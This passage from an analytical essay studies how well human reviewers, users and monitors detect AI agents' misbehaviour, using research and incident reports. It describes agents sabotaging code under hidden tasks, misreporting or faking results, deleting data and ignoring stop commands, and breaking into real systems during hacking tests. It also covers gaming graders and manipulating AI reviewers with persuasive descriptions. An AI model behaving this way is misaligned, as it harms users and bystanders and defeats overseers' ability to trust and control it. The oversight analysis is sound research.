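A fast merge is therefore hard to interpret. The reviewer may have recognised a simple, correct change in thirty seconds, or may have approved it without opening a file. The code's later history can help distinguish these cases. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or slightly less often, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Reviewers' trust therefore looks fairly reasonable for ordinary bugs. But agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the comparison can include only bugs that someone eventually found.

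Reviewers can see most of what predicts a merge without reading much code. Larger changes are merged less often. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises studies in which most of the agents' rejected pull requests failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. Duma's team cites evidence that projects are less likely to accept a change whose description doesn't match its code, and that asking for a specific kind of feedback is associated with more engagement and more merges. On this evidence, an agent would improve its chances of a merge by loosening a failing test.

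Rejections aren't very informative either. In one of the summarised studies, most of the agents' rejected pull requests were closed without a comment on any line of code. The agent's developer would learn only that someone had rejected the change, or perhaps that no one had got around to approving it.

### Who pays for a careful review

Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% had less initial trust in the AI-written ones and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. Some answers differed sharply:

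| Respondents who would | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they were still unsure | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause because nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

They also trusted test coverage less when AI had written the code, which is sensible because the same agent may have written the tests.

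It's less clear that people act this way at work. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a small revision to some code. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but making the code more complex led them to accept more incorrect revisions. In Wu's survey, 55% of developers said that large changes or changes across many files were hard to review, and 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

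Careful reading also takes time that reviewers don't have. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues describes an engineer reviewing 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint, which is usually two weeks. Developers at large organisations traditionally spend 10–15% of their hours on review. In an 80-hour sprint, that is 8 to 12 hours, or 2.4 to 3.6 minutes per pull request. An engineer who did nothing but review would have 24 minutes for each.

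Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, use the same 239 responses to ask who does the extra work. With AI, a change takes little effort to produce, but someone still has to establish why it is needed, whether it works and who will maintain it. If the contributor hasn't done this, the reviewer must, and the paper calls the missing work "reviewability debt". Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a clear reason, real evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions. They were more inclined to postpone, redirect or reject the rest.

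Volunteers with limited time may be right to reject such changes unread. But the agent's developer can then often learn little about the code from a rejection, and more about the person who submitted the change. Newcomers may also be worse off. The paper cites a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was about 18% lower than it would have been without the pressure from AI-generated contributions.

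### An agent with a hidden task

Public records can't show how well reviewers catch sabotage, because nobody knows which pull requests contain it, if any do. Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Coding With "Enemy"*, tested how well 107 developers caught it. Each developer worked for about five hours with one of four frontier models, which had a hidden, harmful task in addition to the developer's task.

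Without an automated monitor, 94% of developers did not detect the sabotage. Of the other developers, who had a monitor that warned them about it, 56% accepted the code anyway.

The 6% who noticed would be only about six people even if all 107 developers had worked without a monitor. The experiment is good evidence that detection was rare, but six people are too few to show much about which developers are good at it. The result is at least consistent with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command. The developers did no better than those testers, even though they had hours with the agent and the testers had only seconds to look at one line.

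The monitor result is more surprising because those developers didn't have to find the problem themselves. Unless they ignored the warning, this looks more like automation bias than complacency. In fairness, they had conflicting outputs from two AI systems, and warnings about code are often wrong.

It therefore matters a good deal whether developers can overrule the monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 89% of harmful changes, the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked the dangerous commands, and developers heed 44% of its warnings. Together they would stop 39% of the harmful changes (0.89 × 0.44). If the monitor could block changes by itself, it would stop 89%, but it would also delay sound work whenever it raised a false alarm. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different experiments with different kinds of harm.

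The experiment may not reflect how well developers catch sabotage in their own work, because the task was artificial and the code was unfamiliar. A developer who has maintained a program for years may notice that something doesn't belong, and has more to lose if it goes wrong. But many real reviewers also spend only minutes on unfamiliar code. Ye and colleagues tested only one kind of harm, and others may be easier or harder to notice. They also gave the models the harmful task, so the 94% measures how developers cope with a model that sabotages their work, not how often models do so unprompted.

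### Later chances to catch a fault

The person who accepts the code is only the first check. Other developers may review it, tests run against it, users complain when it breaks, and programmers read it again whenever they change that part of the program. Code also stays in the project's history, so a suspicious engineer or a better AI model can go back to it years later, whereas most of an agent's other actions leave no such record. This process evidently catches many ordinary faults, including the bugs that Mazloomzadeh's team counted.

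Code review, tests and everyday use are together less likely to catch sabotage than ordinary faults. Tests check for failures that somebody anticipated, and users complain about things that stop working. Code that does its job but also does something harmful may pass the tests and draw no complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 40% of ordinary faults, tests catch half of those remaining, and use reveals 60% of the rest. Of 1,000 faults, 120 survive. If the three rates for sabotage are 6%, 5% and 10%, about 804 of 1,000 acts survive. Only the 6% comes from an experiment, but the other two rates would have to be much higher to make up for such weak review.

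The later checks are also less independent than they seem. In Agarwal's data, two in five of the agents' pull requests had no second reader. If the agent wrote or loosened the tests, they share the faults in its code.

Late discovery can also make damage harder to undo. The company can correct the baker's invoices, which are a few cents off, but it can't recall customer records after a thief has copied them. Bodkin and colleagues worry especially about AI companies that use agents to build new models, because a flaw in the training code can end up in the finished model. Fixing it then means training the model again, if anyone can detect the flaw at all.

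### Should agents review other agents?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that projects should stop requiring human review for most changes, because people were never very good at it. Earlier studies of ordinary code review found that comments mostly concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent, and that reviewers seldom caught deep errors of logic. An agent can read whole files and their history, run the tests, try a fix and repeat the process at any hour. The paper considers it the worst arrangement to have agents write code that people must approve, because this creates a long queue and the eventual approval gives false assurance.

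Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call on a person when it is uncertain or the risk is high. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code where a named person must take legal responsibility. This may not be far from current practice, since *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has already overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

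The experiment by Ye and colleagues supports the claim about false assurance, and there is also some good evidence for the claim that agents can do better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, and the models together found 91%. Any human review of these changes had failed to stop the flaws. But the sample leaves out every flaw that human reviewers did stop, so it can't show what projects would lose without human review.

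But it does reveal a weakness in Monperrus's proposal, whose main safeguard against missed faults is to require several independent agents to agree. If each of eight models missed half the flaws at random, all eight would miss the same flaw about once in 256 changes, or roughly once in this sample, but all eight missed 23. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help much with those.

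Reviews by agents are also rarely independent in practice. Zhong's team found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed code written by an agent, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code. Reviewing agents can also be manipulated. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes tests in which a persuasive description got these agents to approve changes that restored old security flaws. Monperrus accepts that hidden instructions in code are a new danger with no complete defence.

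AI reviewers don't always focus on the problems people want them to check for. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) found that security accounted for 19.1% of human review comments but only 2.0% of the comments from one AI reviewing system, which wrote mostly about best practices and design. Engineers acted on the system's security comments about as often as on those from people. The low share of security comments seems fairly easy to fix by changing the system's instructions.

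In Zhong's data, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Some of the AI's suggestions were presumably poor, and those that developers adopted made the code longer and more complex. But a machine is also easier to ignore than a colleague who can block the merge, so the gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* studies a more cautious AI reviewer, which relies on checks it runs independently of the agent's account of its work and gives no verdict when no such check exists. This separates the changes a machine can verify from those that still need a person, but the reviewer can't determine whether a change was a good idea.

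Handing review to agents would also change the acceptance signal, because a merge would reflect an AI reviewer's verdict instead of a person's. A developer who trained a coding agent on merges would then be training it to write code that an AI reviewer accepts. The first human reaction might come from someone like the baker, who sees the invoice but not the code. Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, but somebody has to recognise which changes those are. The invoicing agent's pull request might not have been recognised as one, since it was supposed to make a page load faster.

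## Who noticed when AI agents misbehaved?

The invoicing agent's faults left traces in different places, so different people could have caught them. This table sorts misbehaviour by what a recipient can see of it.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Example | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faults visible in the output | A legal brief cites a court case that doesn't exist | Anyone who checks the output |
| Faults that show only later | Invoices are a few cents off | People who use the result, once it goes wrong |
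| Actions recorded only in logs | An agent gets onto the internet during a test that should have kept it offline | The company running the agent, or its automated monitor |
| Harm to bystanders | An agent knocks a hobbyist's website offline | The bystander, who may not know that an AI did it |
| Conduct the agent hides or misreports | An agent says that it saved a file when it didn't | Someone with evidence other than the agent's word |

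The rows overlap. For example, an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer harms a bystander and may also misreport what it did. In the incidents below, recipients mostly caught faults they could see, and most of the rest came to light through logs and security systems. Several times, the agent carried on even after people noticed a problem.

### Invented court cases and faked solutions

Courts have some of the clearest examples of recipients catching a visible fault. In March 2023 a lawyer in New York filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later the opposing lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases, and in June the judge fined the lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000. When the lawyer who did the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was.

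Judges and lawyers have caught many more since then. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. Its roundup for May to July 2026 listed 19 incidents under failures of credibility in legal, policy and news documents, including fabricated citations.

Citations suit this kind of checking because looking one up takes a minute or two, the other side gains from finding a fake, and the judge can punish whoever filed it. But the lawyer who used ChatGPT received the citations first and missed the fault. Most people who get work from an AI system have no opponent with a reason to find its mistakes. The court also fined the lawyers, and court procedure doesn't require anyone to tell the AI's developer.

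Users of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, also reported that the model sometimes "hardcoded" tests, meaning it wrote code to return the exact answers a test expected instead of solving the problem. Anthropic says its testing before release had generally shown the same behaviour, so the complaints were correct but didn't reveal a new problem. Anthropic could still learn from them how much the behaviour bothered people in real work.

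### Deleted records and ignored commands

Missing data is hard to overlook. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a product with a coding agent from the software company Replit, and had written his main restrictions in capital letters. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. It also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data.

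Lemkin could see that the records were gone, but to learn that the agent was wrong about recovering them, he had to try it or ask someone else. A user who believed the agent would have reported the deletion but not the false statement. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that the incident first became known on the social network X and attracted enough attention to force an update to Replit's agent. Lemkin's prominence as an investor probably helped, and a less well-known user might have waited longer for a correction.

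People who notice an agent misbehaving can't always stop it right away. A researcher at Meta asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she sent several stop commands from her phone, until she shut the program down herself. She could see what the agent was doing and knew what was wrong, but for a while she couldn't control it. Passi and Singh list control as a separate requirement for oversight.

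Huang argues that approval prompts come at the wrong level. A log might contain 47 approvals of reasonable steps but none of the result they led to. Recipients have an advantage because they judge the result, but they usually see it after the damage is done. An AI tool at Amazon caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. Customers could notice the outage without any training in oversight, but only after it had started.

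### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those may have been impossible, and agents looked elsewhere for answers. The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

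| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages in a shared software store and reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some of this, but the activity continues |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the store | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
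| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store | Responders discover the takeover, shut the store down and rebuild it. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security monitoring flags the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which AI was responsible | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
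| 19–20 July | Agents gain further access inside OpenAI | A security tool raises an alert. OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began. That was 23 days after the alert in June and about eight weeks after its own team had seen agents on the internet.

Hugging Face was a bystander, since it had asked the agents for nothing. Its success is good evidence that outsiders can notice an AI agent's misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence of what people notice without help from AI. An AI system that sorts the company's security records flagged the intrusion, and staff used AI again to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. The hobbyist whose website went down would not have had these AI tools.

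Hugging Face knew about the harm but not its source, which was recorded in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI didn't know about the harm. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that it had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI's alert concerned a different set of actions, so OpenAI might have found the credentials without any public disclosure, but Hugging Face's records made the match much easier to confirm. Chan's proposed identifiers for agents could have sped this up, though an agent that has escaped from a test may not display one.

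People had noticed warning signs before the failures in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several that the company missed or didn't act on. The evidence was also substantial. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent review by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

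OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand in early July how significant the agents' message board was. A hacking test also produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking, which probably made the June alert easier to explain away. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even under this rule, someone who recognised the activity as part of a hacking test might have called the June alert a false alarm.

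OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company expanded this monitoring after it knew what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

A researcher who saw only the test scores would have had little evidence of cheating, because a stolen answer and an honest one can earn the same score. In training, for example, OpenAI found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program had copied it instead and received a reward for success. Some agents tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. There was little evidence of agents trying to fool human reviewers. In the cases OpenAI found, the attempts to change records didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors read, so the cheating could still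 be found by checking those logs.

All this is only indirect evidence about ordinary recipients. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had reduced their safeguards, and nobody at Hugging Face was expecting work from them. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they had the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. The incident therefore can't show how often a customer's agent would do this, or whether the customer would notice. It is better evidence of how a company can lose a warning its own staff have already received.

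### Intrusions that Anthropic found by searching

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Two days later it began reviewing 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been given a simulated target and told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

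Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had detected anything. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

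An outsider did catch part of the third case. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, which limited the damage, but Anthropic learned about the package only by reading its own records. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

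Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, according to a later assessment by the company. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August, about seven months after the intrusion, while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other sources. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, this was a very large police patrol, and it relied on records that no customer or victim could access.

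After an incident was found, it could still be unclear what had happened. On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

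An automated monitor can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tried several monitors on the three incidents from its first report, a new one that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Another new monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal evidence, so an agent's account can mislead people even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

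These were also tests that instructed models to hack without their usual safeguards, and the victims were bystanders. The organisations' failure to notice is some evidence about their computer security, but very little about how carefully people read work they asked for. Still, if Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might not know about most of these incidents even now.

Some of the discoveries in July also led to others. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its agents' victim, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search. Axios reports that Meta said in the following weeks that its models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* includes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported from its own work. A report of one incident can therefore help uncover others if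 it prompts other companies to check their logs.

### What users report in public

One of the largest collections of reports about agents in ordinary use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its users or developers. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

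| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned AI and either scheming or a reaction such as shock, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates and experiments | 698 |

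Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and none scored 9. A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about the report's credibility.

Some of these users caught an agent misreporting what it had done. Claude Opus 4.6 told one user that it had saved some files and confirmed this twice when asked, but it hadn't saved them and the user lost the data. Another agent failed to start a copy of Claude Opus as it was supposed to, then pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months about internal review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

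Users often supported such reports with the agent's own admission. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot accused of lying may agree to please the user or invent a motive. One coding agent faked results to make a broken dashboard look fixed, and said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The faked results are good evidence that something went wrong, but the agent's explanation might also be made up.

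The incident with the highest score, an 8, began when Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change proposed by an agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh wrote about it publicly, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which hadn't been designed to produce this behaviour. A recipient's ordinary rejection exposed a serious problem, but only because the agent reacted to it in public.

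Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested Claude's scoring on 52 posts. Claude's agreement with the human consensus (0.77, where 1 is perfect) was slightly higher than the agreement between the two human reviewers (0.70). But only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so if Claude wrongly passed just one post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is much too small to rule out that error rate.

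The growth in incidents is harder to explain by scoring errors. Monthly incidents rose 4.9 times, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of screened posts rose only 1.7 times. With a constant error rate, mistakes would also have risen about 1.7 times, so something else changed, though not necessarily the models' behaviour. If agents did three times as much work and users became 60% more likely to post good evidence of a problem, reports would rise 4.8 times with no change in how often agents misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes, and they have no count of the tasks in which nothing went wrong.

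With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, the same organisation now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which still relies on users' posts on X. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a record, but the earlier study found 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, so unless the method has changed, July looks more like a return to that level. News coverage of the Hugging Face incident in late July may also have made people more willing to post about misbehaving AI.

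It is also unclear what counts as scheming. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may be pursuing its own aim or may have misunderstood the request, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor ability could explain the more severe harms they found. The distinction matters a lot to someone studying scheming but less if the aim is to raise an alarm, because the developer should want to know about the deleted folder either way.

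### Incidents missing from every list

An incident that nobody noticed can't appear in any of these collections. For example, the developers who missed the sabotage in Ye and colleagues' experiment couldn't have reported it. The AI Incident Database describes its entries as "a snapshot of what has been reported in the public record", and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from X. Their collection has gaps too, because people on X are more likely than most to work in technology, employees often can't share what happens at work, and less experienced users may not recognise that an agent has done something odd.

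A list of reported faults can badly distort people's view of what agents do. Suppose agents commit 1,000 faults that recipients can see and 1,000 that they can't. If people report 10% of the visible faults and 0.2% of the hidden ones, the list will contain 100 visible faults and two hidden ones. A reader will conclude that 98% of misbehaviour is visible, when the true figure is half. The list also can't show how good recipients are at noticing faults, since it includes only faults that somebody noticed.

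The X collection seems to fit this pattern. It includes many cases of deleted files and ignored commands, but no clear case in which a model's stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that such cases may be too subtle for people to notice outside experiments.

Searching logs avoids some of this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone having complained, but it finds only the kinds of behavior people search for. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts began with signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that loosened a test while offline.

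The missing incidents also matter when a developer takes a lack of reports as a sign of safety. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for important work, that warning signs would probably have appeared if any of them had consistently pursued harmful goals. It acknowledged that this argument would not hold for a model that acted only in ways nobody would notice for months, but considered such a model very unlikely at current levels of ability.

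That argument is more convincing for frequent misbehaviour than for rare incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it when the company released the model in February. Anthropic has found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task, so the intrusion doesn't refute the report's argument about harmful goals. But the intrusion was serious, and no warning of it reached Anthropic for about seven months.

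## Can many recipients together catch what each one misses?

The intrusion by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had few possible witnesses. But a faulty program can have thousands of users, and only one of them has to notice the fault and complain, so people who are poor at checking individually might be quite good at it together.

Suppose each of n recipients has the same chance p of catching a fault, and one person's success has no bearing on another's. Each misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one catches it is

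1 − (1 − p)^n

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, 6% of developers noticed the sabotage. If each recipient independently has the same chance of catching a fault, the probability that at least one of 50 catches it is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. Engineers rely on the same arithmetic when they add backups. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the case of a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Two circuits fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

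Recipients who notice a fault also have to report it. If only one in ten of them does, each recipient's chance of noticing and reporting the fault is 0.6%, and the chance that at least one of 50 recipients reports it falls from 95% to 26%. The developer would need about 500 recipients to get back to 95%.

The formula applies when 50 people use the same faulty program or each receive a copy of the same mistake, but not when 50 unrelated outputs have one reader each, as with many of the agents' pull requests in Agarwal's data.

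### When people miss the same things

The formula also assumes that people's misses are unrelated. Suppose instead that every recipient catches the same 6% of faults and misses the rest. Then 50 recipients together catch no more than one does.

Real faults presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard way to model this, called the beta-binomial, gives each fault its own chance of being noticeable, with an average of p across all faults. A correlation ρ measures how far people's catches overlap, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if everyone sees the same faults. Each miss is then evidence that the fault is hard to see. After k recipients have missed it, the chance that the next one catches it is

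p / (1 + kρ/(1 − ρ))

With p at 6% and ρ at 0.2, the first recipient has a 6% chance of catching the fault. If everyone before them has missed it, the second has a 4.8% chance, the eleventh 1.7% and the fiftieth less than 0.5%. Multiplying the fifty chances of a miss (0.94 × 0.952 × 0.96 and so on) gives a 52% chance that everyone misses the fault, so at least one person catches it 48% of the time.

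| Recipients | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Everyone sees the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 28% | 6% |
| 50 | 95% | 48% | 6% |
| 50, if one in ten who notice report it | 26% | 19% | 6% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 74% | 6% |

Reaching 95% detection takes 49 independent recipients, but roughly 900,000 if their correlation is 0.2. The 900,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends heavily on the model's assumptions about almost invisible faults, and the 0.2 is only an illustration. But even a modest correlation means that extra recipients mostly find faults that others have already found.

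People who receive AI outputs are likely to miss the same mistakes. Users of one model see the same kinds of mistakes presented in the same style, and if the model explains a bad change persuasively to one reviewer, it will probably do so to the next. Reviewers with similar training also tend to look in the same places. The correlation is worst, close to 1, when everyone lacks the information needed to spot a mistake. In Kongsilp's simulation of airline bookings, no customer could see the database, so a thousand customers would have known no more about it than one.

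NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews (Norman, 2004, *With safety and security, more can be less*). If each reviewer had independently had just a 6% chance of spotting the error, there would have been a 99.8% chance that at least one would spot it. Norman suspects the reviews missed it partly because so many people were involved. A blind spot shared by the reviewers would also explain the failure.

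### Knowing that someone else will check

People tend to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Norman mentions the best-known example, that a crime with more witnesses is less likely to be reported, and asks how carefully anyone would check something that several people have already approved and several more will look at later.

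*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments. People did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, two such partners found no more failures than one person working alone. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

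A machine partner can have a similar effect. Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for defects on circuit boards. People given boards a robot had already inspected found 3.3 defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. The first group still looked over almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high, so they may not have realised they were paying less attention. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers note that people in a laboratory know someone is watching them. One of them, Onnasch, expects a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts than in their 90-minute task.

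A 25% loss would do little damage by itself in a large group. It would cut p from 6% to 4.5%, and 50 independent recipients would still catch 90% of faults. But the loss might grow with the size of the group. If each of the 50 put in a fiftieth of the effort, and their chance of catching a fault fell in proportion, together they would catch slightly fewer faults than one person checking properly.

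Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applied this concern to nuclear sites, where officials wanted more guards after the attacks of September 2001. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how quickly people slacken. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn changed this so that each additional guard takes away 15% of what remains. Putting both versions into the pooling formula gives:

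| Guards | Everyone loses 15 percentage points | Everyone loses 15% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn's version seems more realistic, since many organisations protect important sites with far more than six guards, which they would be unlikely to do if six were useless. Neither version was based on data, though. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effect was, and suggested measuring it in mock attacks. The effect also needs to be measured in code reviewers, using planted faults instead of mock attackers.

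Sagan also warned that people take greater risks when they believe they have a backup. A passage reprinted by Farnam Street gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in one of its rockets from working, and managers took comfort from the second seal behind it, but the cold affected both. An AI developer might similarly give an agent wider permissions because thousands of users will be watching it, even though they may all be unable to see the same thing. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three concerns (shared failures, slackening and overconfidence). A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but it is weak evidence of how large they are in practice.

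When organisations require a second check, the second person sometimes doesn't check independently. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues of hospitals that required two people to check medicines. Staff complied more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were independent in only about 1% of cases. A checker who hears the first person's answer tends to confirm it. Code reviewers are in the same position when they see a colleague's approval, or the AI agent's own summary, before they read the code.

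Diffusion of responsibility can also stop people from reporting what they notice. A user who finds a bug in a popular product may reasonably assume that somebody else has written in about it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a fix is worth $100 to each person who has noticed the bug, a report takes $10 worth of time, and one report is enough. Someone who is the only witness will report it. With n witnesses, each is indifferent between reporting and staying silent when there is a 10% chance that none of the others will report. If they all settle on that balance, the chance that nobody reports is

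0.1^(n/(n − 1))

The chance that nobody reports is 1% with two witnesses and about 9.5% with 50. The loss is fairly small because the fix is worth ten times as much to each witness as a report costs. If the fix were worth only $12 to each witness, the chance with 50 witnesses would be about 83%, even though together they would gain $600 from a $10 report.

### Many eyes on open-source software

Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, so these projects have long tested whether having more people look for bugs helps. Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often* makes the optimistic claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond, a programmer, called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel. The argument relies on variety as well as numbers. Each new user stresses the program in a different way and brings different tools and ways of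 looking at it, so any given bug is likely to be easy for someone. In terms of the model above, Raymond's argument assumes a low correlation.

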